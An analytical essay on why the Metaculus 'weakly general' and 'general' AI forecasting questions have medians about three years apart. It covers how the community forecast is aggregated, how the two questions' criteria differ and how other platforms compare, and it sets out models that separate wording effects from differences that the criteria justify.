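# Spreads between related AGI forecasting questions as evidence of wording effects

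## The AGI questions on forecasting platforms and how their medians are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People disagree about where the threshold lies, so anyone forecasting its arrival first has to define a test for it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has had two questions with such tests since 2020. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and the other asks about the first "general" system and sets harder criteria. In autumn 2026, Metaculus displayed a combined forecast of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

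Each of these dates is a community median, the date by which the platform's combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The spread is the distance between the two medians on the same day, here three years and two months. Both medians need to come from the same day because they can move fast. Later that autumn, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at 15 April 2030, almost seven months earlier than before. Subtracting the older date for the weak AGI question from this new date would give a spread that may never have existed.

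The weak question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is number 3479 on the site. It opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. Metaculus opened the strong question, number 5121, on 23 August 2020, and it closes a week before the weak one. By autumn 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak question and about 1,900 on the strong one.

Forecasters may have produced the three-year spread by going through both lists of criteria and concluding that the harder items, such as a robot that can put together a model car, will take about three years longer. Or they may hold one rough view of when AI will become generally capable, and shift it a few years for the word "weakly" without much regard to the criteria. In that case, some of the spread may be a framing effect, which is a difference in answers caused by how a question is worded rather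 than by differences between the events themselves. Journalists and policy analysts tend to quote one of these dates without its criteria. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the AGI question is among the most cited on the platform.

### From one forecaster's curve to a community median

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. On its early questions, forecasters gave the probability of a yes. In December 2016, the site added questions whose answer is a number or a date (Metaculus, *Me-calculus*, 2016). On a date question, forecasters spread a fixed amount of probability over a range of dates, more narrowly the surer they feel.

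Metaculus forecasters draw their probability curves with sliders. According to the site's *FAQ*, a square slider moves the peak of the curve and round ones change its shape. A forecaster can add up to five curves and weight them, so someone who expects AGI either within two years or not for decades can draw two peaks. If the range has an open end, the forecaster can also leave some probability beyond it. In July 2025, for instance, the combined forecast that Metaculus displayed for the weak AGI question put 1.5% on dates after 2200.

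Three dates summarise a curve of this kind. A quarter of the probability falls before the lower quartile, half before the median, and three quarters before the upper quartile. For the autumn 2026 pair, the quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 on the weak question, and 26 March 2028 and October 2036 on the strong one. So the middle half of the weak forecast covers about three years, roughly as long as the spread, and the middle half of the strong forecast covers eight and a half. The two ranges overlap by more than a year and a half. The spread is the difference between the medians of two wide, lopsided curves, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a precise prediction of a three-year wait.

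Metaculus combines the 1,900 curves into one by keeping only each person's latest forecast, ranking these from oldest to newest, and giving the forecast at rank $n$ a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. If all 1,900 forecasts on the strong question still stand, the newest sixty or so carry half of the total weight, and a forecast in the middle of the ranking has about three millionths of the weight of the newest one. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with $N$ forecasters, about $\sqrt{N}$ of them have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. That is about 44 people here, so a burst of newcomers can shift the median even when nobody has changed their mind.

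Metaculus often calls the result a "time-weighted median". The weight depends on a forecast's place in the queue, not its age in days, so a two-year-old forecast loses no weight on a question that nobody visits. Metaculus uses "median" both for the way it combines people's forecasts and for the halfway date of the combined curve, which is the date in the headline. The quartiles also describe this curve, so quartiles of 2028 and 2036 do not mean that half of the forecasters named a date between those years, although people often read them that way.

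Until November 2024 Metaculus also ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with a good record, so a figure in an older article may not be a community median. More recently, the site began to withdraw forecasts that their owners have not updated or reaffirmed within a set period, by default 10% of the question's lifetime. That is a sensible safeguard on a question that runs for a year, but on one that runs from 2020 to 2200, 10% is eighteen years, so by default no forecast from January 2020 lapses before 2038. The medians on the AGI questions therefore stay current almost entirely because of the steep weighting toward recent forecasts.

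### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus scores a forecast on a date question by the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the correct date. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters can't expect to do better by misreporting their beliefs. But Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the site averages the score over the whole period from opening to scheduled close, and enters zeros for the time after an early resolution. Questions that close in 2200 therefore give low scores if they resolve early. Suppose the weak question resolves in September 2027, its median forecast as of autumn 2026. It will have been open for less than eight of its 180 years, or a little over 4%. The best possible score on a date question that runs its full course is 183 points against a chance baseline, but a forecaster who had been perfectly right about the weak question since the first day would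 collect about 8.

So the points give people little reason to study the exact terms of these two questions, though they may have other reasons. Metaculus mentions leaderboards, medals, tournament prizes and, above all, the wish to be right and to contribute something useful. The community has also done fairly well on AI questions that have resolved. When Metaculus staff checked 88 of them with numeric or date answers, the community prediction had an average error score of 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range (lower is better). It is hard to say how far that record applies to a question with a horizon of decades, and the staff warned that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

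Prediction markets instead use a price as the crowd's probability. On Kalshi, which uses real money, traders buy shares in an event when they think it is more likely than the current price implies. Those who stake more have more influence on the price, and misreading a criterion costs them money. Manifold works the same way with play money. Its copy of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, resolves by the Metaculus criteria and at one point showed an expected date of about 2036 from 23 traders. That date is not comparable with a Metaculus median because it is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival makes an average years later but barely moves a median.

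### What the two questions ask for

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text of the weak question, and a forum post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, quotes both lists of criteria, which have four items each. The table pairs the items by rough subject, but only for convenience, because neither question refers to the other's list.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
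|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of Loebner Silver Prize standard, and do so reliably. (In a Turing test judges try to tell a machine from a person; the Loebner silver was for text-only chat.) | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files. (The judges ask hard questions and try to unmask the machine.) |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. (These are sentences with an ambiguous word that only common sense can settle.) | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. (This is MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.) |
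| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on a full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. (The SAT is the American college admission test.) | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with a single answer to each. (APPS is a collection of programming tasks; "interview-level" is its middle tier.) |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. (The game gives points so rarely that trial and error gets a learner almost nowhere.) | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions. (This is a test of general robotic skill on a kit with many small parts.) |

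The preambles also set different standards. The weak list is supposed to contain only things that a typical college-educated person could easily do, while the strong list requires things that at least some humans can do. The text does not guarantee that a system good enough for the strong question is also good enough for the weak one.

Several items restrict how a system gets its result, so a system can have the capability being tested and still fail the criteria. A model could answer every SAT question correctly and still fail the SAT item because its developers trained it on a large part of the internet that included more than ten SAT exams. Similarly, a program that masters *Montezuma's Revenge* after years of simulated play does not meet the 100-hour limit. A forecaster who reads the list has to consider whether anyone will bother to build or test a system that meets these restrictions,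 which a forecaster thinking only about how capable AI will be in 2027 has no reason to do.

Both questions also require a "single unified software system". For the weak question, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. The author included this requirement more to rule out a bundle of specialised programs under one label than to test introspection. It can matter as much as any of the four items, since developers might meet each item with a different system, which would leave the question unresolved.

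Some forecasters read the resolution criteria closely. In a play-money market on the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader staked 500 units on No and cited the *Montezuma's Revenge* and unified-system requirements as the reason. Another declined to bet because the resolution depended on the agreement of "industry experts". These two examples from a small market show that some traders take the criteria into account, but not whether enough forecasters do so to move a median of 1,800 forecasters.

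The strong question opened in August 2020, but its text mentions the APPS benchmark, which Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues published in 2021, and describes the model car as "circa-2021". The present wording must therefore date from after the first forecasts. Metaculus lets its administrators edit a live question, though it says they take great care not to change the terms unless they have to. The earliest medians for the strong question may thus be based on slightly different wording from the later ones.

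The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria, or when its developers credibly state that it can. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. For the strong question, one demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the model car task, and Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

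The weak question resolves to the date on which the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later. This makes the lower quartile in the autumn 2026 reading less strange than it looks. The quartile was 23 September 2026, close to the date of the reading, so the combined forecast gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public or about to be. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that forecasters never updated, but a forecaster can also reasonably believe that the system already exists and nobody has yet tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

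## Choosing questions whose medians can be compared

The strong question can resolve before the weak one because only the weak one includes *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could meet the strong question's criteria while the weak question stays open because nobody has tried the system on the game. How much this matters depends on what makes two medians comparable.

The most useful property is containment, which means that anything that satisfies the harder question also satisfies the easier one. For every date $t$, it follows that

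$$P(\text{strong by } t) \le P(\text{weak by } t)$$

and a coherent forecaster's strong median can't be earlier than their weak one, whatever they believe about AI. The spread then has a clear meaning: it is the extra time that forecasters allow for the extra requirements, plus any framing effect. Without containment, each question has difficulties that the other lacks, and even the sign of the spread is hard to interpret.

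The remaining tests keep everything except the wording as constant as possible. Both figures should come from the same platform on the same day and be the same type of aggregate. The same people should have made both forecasts, or the spread will partly measure a disagreement between two groups. On Metaculus, overlap among recent forecasters matters most, because the newest sixty or so carry half the weight. The resolution rules should also be similar, because a question that requires an official test may resolve years after one that can resolve on a developer's claim.

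The weak and strong questions meet most of these criteria. They share a platform and a type of aggregate, and Metaculus lists both medians on one page. Its forecaster counts, 1,800 and 1,900, suggest a large overlap in forecasters but don't prove one. The resolution rules differ slightly. According to Our World in Data's text, the weak question's panel of three rules only on disputes. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the strong question, which such a panel can resolve by vote without a full demonstration or a developer's statement.

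### Does meeting the strong criteria mean meeting the weak ones?

A machine that passes the strong question's two hours of adversarial questioning, with images and audio, would almost certainly also pass the weak question's text-only, Loebner-type test. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), the Loebner-type test is the hardest of the four weak criteria because it is the only adversarial one. If that is right, the strong question covers the most important part of the weak question. Deciding what counts as an equivalent test still takes some judgement, and the prize itself may not help, because Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as ambiguous.

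The language items are also close. It is hard to imagine a system that passes the strong Turing test but can't work out what a pronoun refers to, even though an average of 90% on exam questions doesn't logically guarantee 90% on Winograd schemas.

The SAT item is more awkward. The strong question's exam set includes school and college mathematics, so a system that passes it probably has the ability the SAT item tests. But only the weak question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data, so a system trained on hundreds of them could meet every strong criterion and fail this weak one.

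None of the strong items implies success at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The closest is the model car, but a robot that can follow written assembly instructions might not be able to learn a video game from the screen in 100 hours.

So containment fails on two items, and the inequality needs a correction:

$$P(\text{strong by } t) \le P(\text{weak by } t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that by date $t$ the strong question has resolved and the weak one has not. At the strong median, the strong question's probability is 50%, so the weak question's must be at least 50% minus $\varepsilon$. Suppose forecasters put $\varepsilon$ at 5%. In the autumn 2026 reading, a quarter of the weak question's probability fell in the eleven months before its median, so five percentage points correspond to a little over two months. The strong median could then come about two months before the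 weak one without contradiction. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, it could come four and a half months before. The rule should therefore be that the strong median never comes first by more than a few months, unless forecasters think the loophole is likely to matter.

The actual forecasts are far from this limit. The weak question's median was September 2027, and the strong question's lower quartile was March 2028. The probability by September 2027 was therefore 50% for the weak question and below 25% for the strong one. Together, the forecasts make "weak only" at least 25 percentage points more likely than "strong only" at that date.

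The loophole is also easier to close for the game than for the SAT. Developers can resolve the weak question with a credible statement, and a company whose robot has just built a model Ferrari could test it on an Atari game. A late test might still produce a tie, because the weak question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities became public, although the arbiters could choose the date the game result appeared. No later test can remove SAT exams from a system's training data, so someone would have to train another system or the arbiters would have to be lenient.

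These extra conditions can also narrow the spread. If forecasters take them seriously, the weak median moves later and the strong one stays where it is, so the spread is smaller than the extra difficulty of the strong Turing test and the robotics task would justify. A narrow spread could mean that forecasters expect robots to advance quickly, or that they expect nobody to attempt *Montezuma's Revenge*.

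### Turing-test questions as alternatives

Several questions avoid long lists of criteria by asking only about a Turing test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation, with judges and human participants who know AI systems well. Manifold's *AGI When?* asks for the year in which a system exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial" test. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, asks about a public bet in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil backed the machines and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor backed the human judges. Manifold has a market on the same test, whose price appears beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*

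| Question | Latest reading | Type of figure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus) | 10 May 2029 (October 2025) | Median date | 175 |
| AGI When? (Manifold) | 2046 (May 2026) | Average year | About 1,100 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 (Barnett) | 85% (October 2025) | Probability | 525 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor test by the end of 2029 (Manifold) | 52% (November 2025) | Probability | Not shown |

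The best second pair is the long Turing test and the strong question. Both have median dates on the same platform, and the strong question includes a two-hour adversarial test. Containment is again imperfect, because the strong question's judges need not be experts on AI. The long Turing test also has only 175 forecasters, so by the platform's rule of thumb about 13 people can move its median. Its October 2025 median needs to be compared with the strong question's median from the same day, not one from autumn 2026. Pairing it with the weak question works less well, because an expert Turing test doesn't cover Atari games and the weak question's Loebner-type test need not have expert judges. The long Turing test is more useful as a component question, meaning one about a single criterion, than as half of a spread.

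"AGI When?" should give an earlier date than the strong question, since it requires neither a robot nor exam scores. Yet its May 2026 figure of 2046 is about thirteen years later than Metaculus's June median for the strong question, February 2033. The "AGI When?" figure is an average rather than a median, but that can't explain the whole gap. On a scale that ends in 2050, an average of 2046 allows a probability of at most about 30% for the years up to 2035, whereas the Metaculus forecast gave more than 50% to a harder event in that period. Either the two groups disagree, or at least one of the figures is a poor guide to what people believe.

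The market's history suggests that its figure is unreliable. It was 2031 in April 2025, 2034 a month later and 2032 that December. In March 2026 it was 2036 at one reading and 2038 at another. One trader sold their shares because a pass requires someone to run the test and someone to build a model that pretends to be human, and the leading developers try to prevent such pretending. By that argument, the market could resolve years after AGI arrives. Demonstration lag is the time between a system being able to meet the criteria and someone publicly showing or stating that it does. This lag would make the market's date late even if forecasts of the capability itself were early.

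According to its description, the Manifold market is meant to find the community's median, but its headline date is an average. When the headline was 2031, one trader added up the yearly probabilities and found 62% by the end of 2029, so the median was 2029 or earlier. Another trader saw 2030 on both Manifold and Metaculus and concluded that the gap between the sites had closed, while noting that the definitions differed. The matching dates were not much evidence of agreement, because Manifold's was an average for a Turing test and Metaculus's was a median for a test that also includes robotics.

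Kalshi's question on a Turing test before 2030 and the Kurzweil–Kapor questions produce a probability for one deadline, which can't give a median. That probability can still be compared with a date question by checking how much of the date curve falls before the same deadline. In October 2025, the curve for the long Turing test reached 50% in May 2029 and 75% in October 2033, so perhaps 55% of it fell before 2030. The Kurzweil–Kapor question on the same site stood at 85%. The 30-point gap may come from the expert judges, from different forecasters or from asking for a probability instead of a date, so two Turing test questions can be a poor pair even on one platform.

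A shared label is an even weaker reason to compare two questions. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance on the strong question being resolved by a system that doesn't deserve to be called AGI. Seven traders are too few to settle the matter, but their forecast illustrates why the strong question's criteria don't include those of every question with "AGI" in its title.

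### The same wording on two platforms

Manifold's copy of the strong question works as a control because it uses the same criteria on a different platform, so the criteria can't explain any difference between its date and the Metaculus median. In December 2025, Manifold's expected year was 2036.04, while the Metaculus median was about 2033. That gap of about three years is roughly as large as the spread between the weak and strong medians in autumn 2026.

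People with identical beliefs could produce this gap. Shares in this kind of numeric market pay in proportion to where the result falls on the scale. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes a similar rule, under which 100 "yes" shares pay 30 units if the market resolves at 30%. Traders profit by buying whenever the average payout they expect is above the price, which pushes the price towards that average. Very late dates pull the average past the median.

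The June 2026 forecast on Metaculus gives an idea of how far. Its quartiles were 20 March 2029 and June 2041, with the median in February 2033, so these dates cut the curve into four equal parts. If the probability in each of the earlier three parts centres on the midpoint, the average year is roughly

$$\frac{2027.8 + 2031.2 + 2037.3 + x}{4}$$

where $x$ is the average year within the last part, from June 2041 onwards. With $x = 2050$ the result is about 2036.6, with 2060 it is 2039.1, and with 2070 it is 2041.6. The median is February 2033 in every case. A gap of three and a half to eight and a half years can therefore arise with no change of wording and no disagreement. If anything, the copy's 2036 is slightly early for traders who share the beliefs on Metaculus.

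This assumes that the copy uses a linear scale. Manifold also offers a logarithmic scale, which compresses distant years. If a trader gives equal chances to 2030 and 2090 in a market that runs from 2026 to 2100, those beliefs correspond to 2060 on the linear scale and about 2043 on the logarithmic one. If the copy uses a logarithmic scale, the displayed year would usually be much closer to the median, and the three-year gap would need another explanation.

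Inactivity could provide one. The copy stood at 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, and by April 2026 it had moved only to 2036.38, still with 23 traders. A price that stays the same for eight months can't reflect the AI news of those months. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that a market gains most of its accuracy from the first 1,000 units of trading, and traders had exchanged about 12,000 on this one, but that volume had built up over the market's whole life.

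The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is a cleaner control because both platforms give a probability for nearly the same deadline, so the comparison doesn't depend on averages or medians. Metaculus was 33 percentage points higher, though the readings were a month apart. On the Metaculus curve for the long Turing test, even 25 points took more than four years to accumulate after the median. Different resolution rules may explain part of the gap, since another market on the bet, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, counts only the test that the Long Now Foundation arranges. Even so, forecasters on two platforms can be years apart on almost the same event, so comparing a weak date from one platform with a strong date from another can't isolate the effect of the criteria.

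## What each explanation predicts for the spread

Even on one platform and one day, a spread proves nothing by itself, because different events should have different dates. A spread combines the difference that the criteria justify with any framing effect:

$$S = J + F$$

Here $S$ is the spread, $J$ is the number of years forecasters would put between the two dates if they judged both lists of criteria with care, and $F$ is the framing effect. Anyone can look up $S$, but $J$ is unobserved, so a three-year spread could be $3 + 0$, $1 + 2$ or $5 - 2$. The last case can arise if forecasters see "general AI" in both titles and give nearly the same date twice, which makes the spread narrower than $J$.

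Both terms can be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports survey medians 69 years apart for two definitions of highly capable AI, and shifts of ten to fifteen years when a single definition was framed in different ways. So we can't tell from the size of a spread which term produced it. Changes in the spread over time are more useful, because forecasters who reason in different ways should react differently to the same news.

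### Three ways to arrive at the two dates

Forecasters may answer the title without considering the resolution criteria, such as the one about *Montezuma's Revenge*. They may read "weakly general AI" and think "soon", then read "general AI" and think "a few years after that". Under this headline explanation, swapping the two questions' criteria while keeping their titles would not change the medians. How people turn the word "weakly" into a date is unclear. Some might subtract a fixed number of years from their AGI date, while others might divide the time remaining until that date by three.

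According to the threshold explanation, forecasters have a view of how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, and they treat each list as a mark on that one scale. The items matter only for how high they collectively set the mark. This shortcut is sensible if abilities tend to improve together.

The criteria explanation assumes that forecasters do more work than the other explanations require. They would have to estimate a date for each item on the list, take the latest, and add the time until somebody demonstrates a system that does everything on the list.

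The roughly 1,800 forecasters may use different methods, so the combined forecast can behave like a mixture. The "key factors" that Metaculus users propose and vote on are a small clue to those methods. In October 2025, the top factor on Anthony's weak question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22. On the strong question, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows 84 votes for a Taiwan war and 52 for strong US regulation in March 2026. None of the top factors on either page was a listed criterion. This fits the headline and threshold explanations a little better, but a war would delay every item on both lists, so people who estimated each item separately could also have voted for it.

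### One capability with two thresholds

Suppose capability grows by $g$ units a year, the weak threshold lies $a$ units above today's level and the strong threshold lies $b$ units above it, with $a$ smaller than $b$. Then

$$\text{time to weak} = \frac{a}{g}, \qquad \text{time to strong} = \frac{b}{g}, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{b-a}{g}$$

The remaining-time ratio is the time to the strong median divided by the time to the weak median. In this model it equals $b/a$, because the rate cancels, so news about the rate changes the spread but not the ratio. A gain in capability brings both thresholds closer by the same amount, which changes the ratio and leaves the spread as it was.

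Take $a = 20$, $b = 60$ and $g = 10$. The weak threshold is two years away and the strong one six.

| What happens | Years to weak | Years to strong | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Capability jumps by 10 units | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The rate doubles | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The jump and the doubling together | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Criterion news takes a year off the weak question alone | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
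| A year passes and AI improves as expected | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A year passes and AI does not improve | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

A jump of 10 units equals a year of progress, so both dates come a year earlier and the spread stays the same. Doubling the rate of progress halves both waits, which brings the weak date forward by one year and the strong date by three. The spread halves, but the ratio between the waits stays the same. Both changes are general capability news, meaning news that AI is better or improving faster overall.

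Criterion news concerns one listed item. For example, a company might show a chatbot that has also learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, without making AI any better at anything else. The threshold model doesn't naturally represent this kind of news. To get one year and six years, someone has to lower $a$ from 20 to 10 by hand and leave $b$ unchanged.

The last two rows involve no announcement. If AI improves on schedule for a year, both dates stay the same and both waits get a year shorter. The ratio climbs from 3 to 5, as it does after a jump in capability, so a rising ratio is informative only if the dates have also moved. If AI makes no progress for a year, both dates become a year later. The weak median has behaved this way, moving from October 2027 in October 2025 to June 2028 in a mid-2026 Metaculus reading, so the event stayed about two years away.

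This kind of slip can happen without disappointing news, because as dates pass without a qualifying system, the probability on them moves to later dates. In the autumn 2026 forecast on Metaculus, half of the weak question's probability fell before September 2027 and a quarter after November 2029. If September 2027 arrives without a qualifying system and nobody has learned anything else, only the later half will remain, and the weak median will slip by more than two years, to November 2029. The strong median would slip too, so the spread could widen or narrow depending on the shapes of the two curves.

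### How well the simple arithmetic holds up

Davidson (2023) used a model like this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate the time between an AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and one that could automate all of them. The estimate is roughly a distance divided by an average speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) needed to train the better system. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes eight years.

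A newer example comes from a group that forecasts the "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters, Daniel, estimated that AI made programmers at such companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the median case of the group's fuller model, the threshold is a speed-up of 32. That adds only three and a half months, because growing from 19 to 31 takes less than one doubling.

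Survey results offer a test of the ratio. Sarma and colleagues give medians for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first median moved from 2060 to 2047 and the second from 2164 to 2116, so the spread fell from 104 years to 69. Measured from each survey's year, the waits fell from 38 and 142 years to 24 and 93, but the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.9. A faster rate would produce this pattern, but so would respondents ignoring the definitions and shortening every answer by about a third.

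The model uses a constant rate, but the real rate probably varies, and the effect on the spread depends on why. If AI speeds up research on AI, the rate rises with capability. Getting from the first threshold to the second then takes the same time whenever it begins, so a jump in level still leaves the spread unchanged. If the rate depends on the date instead, a jump can change the spread. In Davidson's simple version, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run. If capability, in the table's units, grows by 10 a year for four years and by 5 a year after that, the thresholds are two and eight years away. A jump of 10 units brings them to one and six years away. The spread shrinks from six years to five because more of the growth between the thresholds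 happens in the fast period.

Real news also tends to bring both a higher level and a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI progress. On three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth showed no acceleration, and the other three focus on programming and mathematics. A forecaster who thinks about coding and one who thinks about robots could reasonably draw different conclusions about $g$ from the same releases.

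The two kinds of update can also follow from each other. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that more useful AI speeds up AI research, so evidence that AI is further along is also evidence that it will improve faster this year. Davidson found a similar link in the model. If AGI is easier to develop than people thought, the milestones are closer together and developers move between them faster. Evidence that AI is further along than expected should therefore narrow the spread more often than the row for a pure jump suggests.

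Forecasters can change their minds about the thresholds too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel's date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates for a more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. The reasons the group gave included a faster rate and a lower threshold, though the dates alone would fit the pattern of a jump in capability. Daniel now thought that the length of task AI can handle doubled every four months rather than every five and a half, and that an automated coder had to handle tasks that take a person one year rather than three. Cutting the required task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace. A faster rate alone should have moved the harder milestone by more than the easier one,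 so the equal shifts don't show everything that changed.

The model also assumes that medians behave like single numbers. This is exactly true if forecasters are unsure only about $g$, because every possible rate gives both waits the same ratio. It is only approximately true if they are also unsure where the thresholds lie. A comment under *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* notes that, in general, the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.

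### The latest criterion and the demonstration lag

Pricing the items one by one leads to a different formula. If $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the dates when a system could first meet each criterion, and $L$ is the demonstration lag, the question resolves at

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4) + L$$

The requirement for a single unified system works like a fifth item. The invented numbers below don't include it, and they give the same two and six years as before.

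| Weak question | Months from now | Strong question | Months from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 0 | Exam questions | 0 |
| SAT mathematics | 3 | Programming problems | 3 |
| Turing test | 6 | Adversarial Turing test | 30 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 18 | Model car | 66 |
| Demonstration lag | 6 | Demonstration lag | 6 |
| **Resolution** | **24** | **Resolution** | **72** |

Solving the SAT item tomorrow would not move the weak question's date, because the game would still take 18 months. News that the game will be solved a year sooner moves the weak question from 24 months away to 12. The game and the Turing test are then both six months away, so further progress on the game alone would not move the date further. For the strong question, solving the adversarial Turing test a year sooner has no effect, but solving the model car task two years sooner moves the date from 72 months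 away to 48 and halves the original spread.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* takes a similar view of the weak question. It says the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed broad ability with language and Agent57 did the same with Atari games, and that it remains open because a single system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours.

When the dates are uncertain, progress on an easy item has a small effect instead of none. Suppose that, by some date, the game item has a 55% chance of being met and the other three weak items have a 95% chance each, all independent of one another. The chance that all four are met is $0.55 \times 0.95^3$, or about 47%. Certainty about one of the easy items would raise that by about 2.5 percentage points, while certainty about the game would raise it by about 39.

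The same multiplication shows why forecasters can't use the latest of the items' median dates as the median for the whole list. If each of four independent items has a 50% chance of being achieved by January 2028, the chance that all four are achieved by then is only about 6%. If they are always achieved together, it is 50%. In that extreme case the items behave as one capability, so the threshold model is the version of the criteria model in which progress on one item always brings equal progress on the rest. Redwood Research found a reason to doubt that progress is this uniform, even within software. The length of task that AI could complete half the time was around 20 times greater on work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas than on a standard set of tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. The gap between AI's ability to program and its ability to assemble a model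 car is presumably larger.

Demonstration lag makes a forecast of an event differ from a forecast of a capability. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* advises anyone who surveys forecasters to state whether they want the date when something happens or when it becomes feasible. Metaculus asks for the date when it happens. On the weak question, the lag can last for years if no developer bothers to train a chatbot on an old Atari game. Slow judges don't add to the lag, since a late ruling doesn't change the question's resolution date.

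Adding the same lag to both questions changes the ratio of the waits but not the spread. With a one-year lag, the threshold model's waits of two and six years become three and seven, so the spread is still four years but the ratio falls from 3 to 2.3. If the rate of progress then doubles, the waits become two and four years. The spread halves as before, but the ratio falls to 2 because faster progress doesn't shorten the lag.

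Unequal lags affect the spread more. The weak question may have the longer lag, because an Atari result has little commercial value, whereas a robotics company would probably be glad to film its robot assembling a Ferrari. With 18 months of lag on the weak question and none on the strong one, the wait is three and a half years for the weak question and six for the strong one. Doubling the rate of progress cuts these waits to two and a half years and three years, so the spread drops from two and a half years to six months. The weak date moves less because faster progress doesn't shorten its lag.

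### The predictions side by side

| What happens | Forecasters answer the title | One capability, two thresholds | Each criterion priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is suddenly better overall | Both medians earlier, by equal years or in equal proportion | Both earlier by equal years; spread holds, ratio rises | Each median moves as far as its last item does |
| AI starts to improve faster | Same reaction as to a jump | Strong moves more; spread shrinks, ratio holds | Spread usually shrinks; weak may stick on its lag |
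| Progress on the weak question's last item | No change, unless the press calls it AGI | Little change, or both move if it suggests general progress | Weak earlier; spread widens |
| Progress on the strong question's last item | No change, unless the press calls it AGI | Little change, or both move if it suggests general progress | Strong earlier; spread shrinks |
| Progress on an item that is not the last | No change | Little change | Almost no change |
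| A year passes without news | Both dates slip if AGI is always "a few years away" | Dates hold if progress was on schedule; ratio rises | Dates hold, unless nobody attempts a demonstration |

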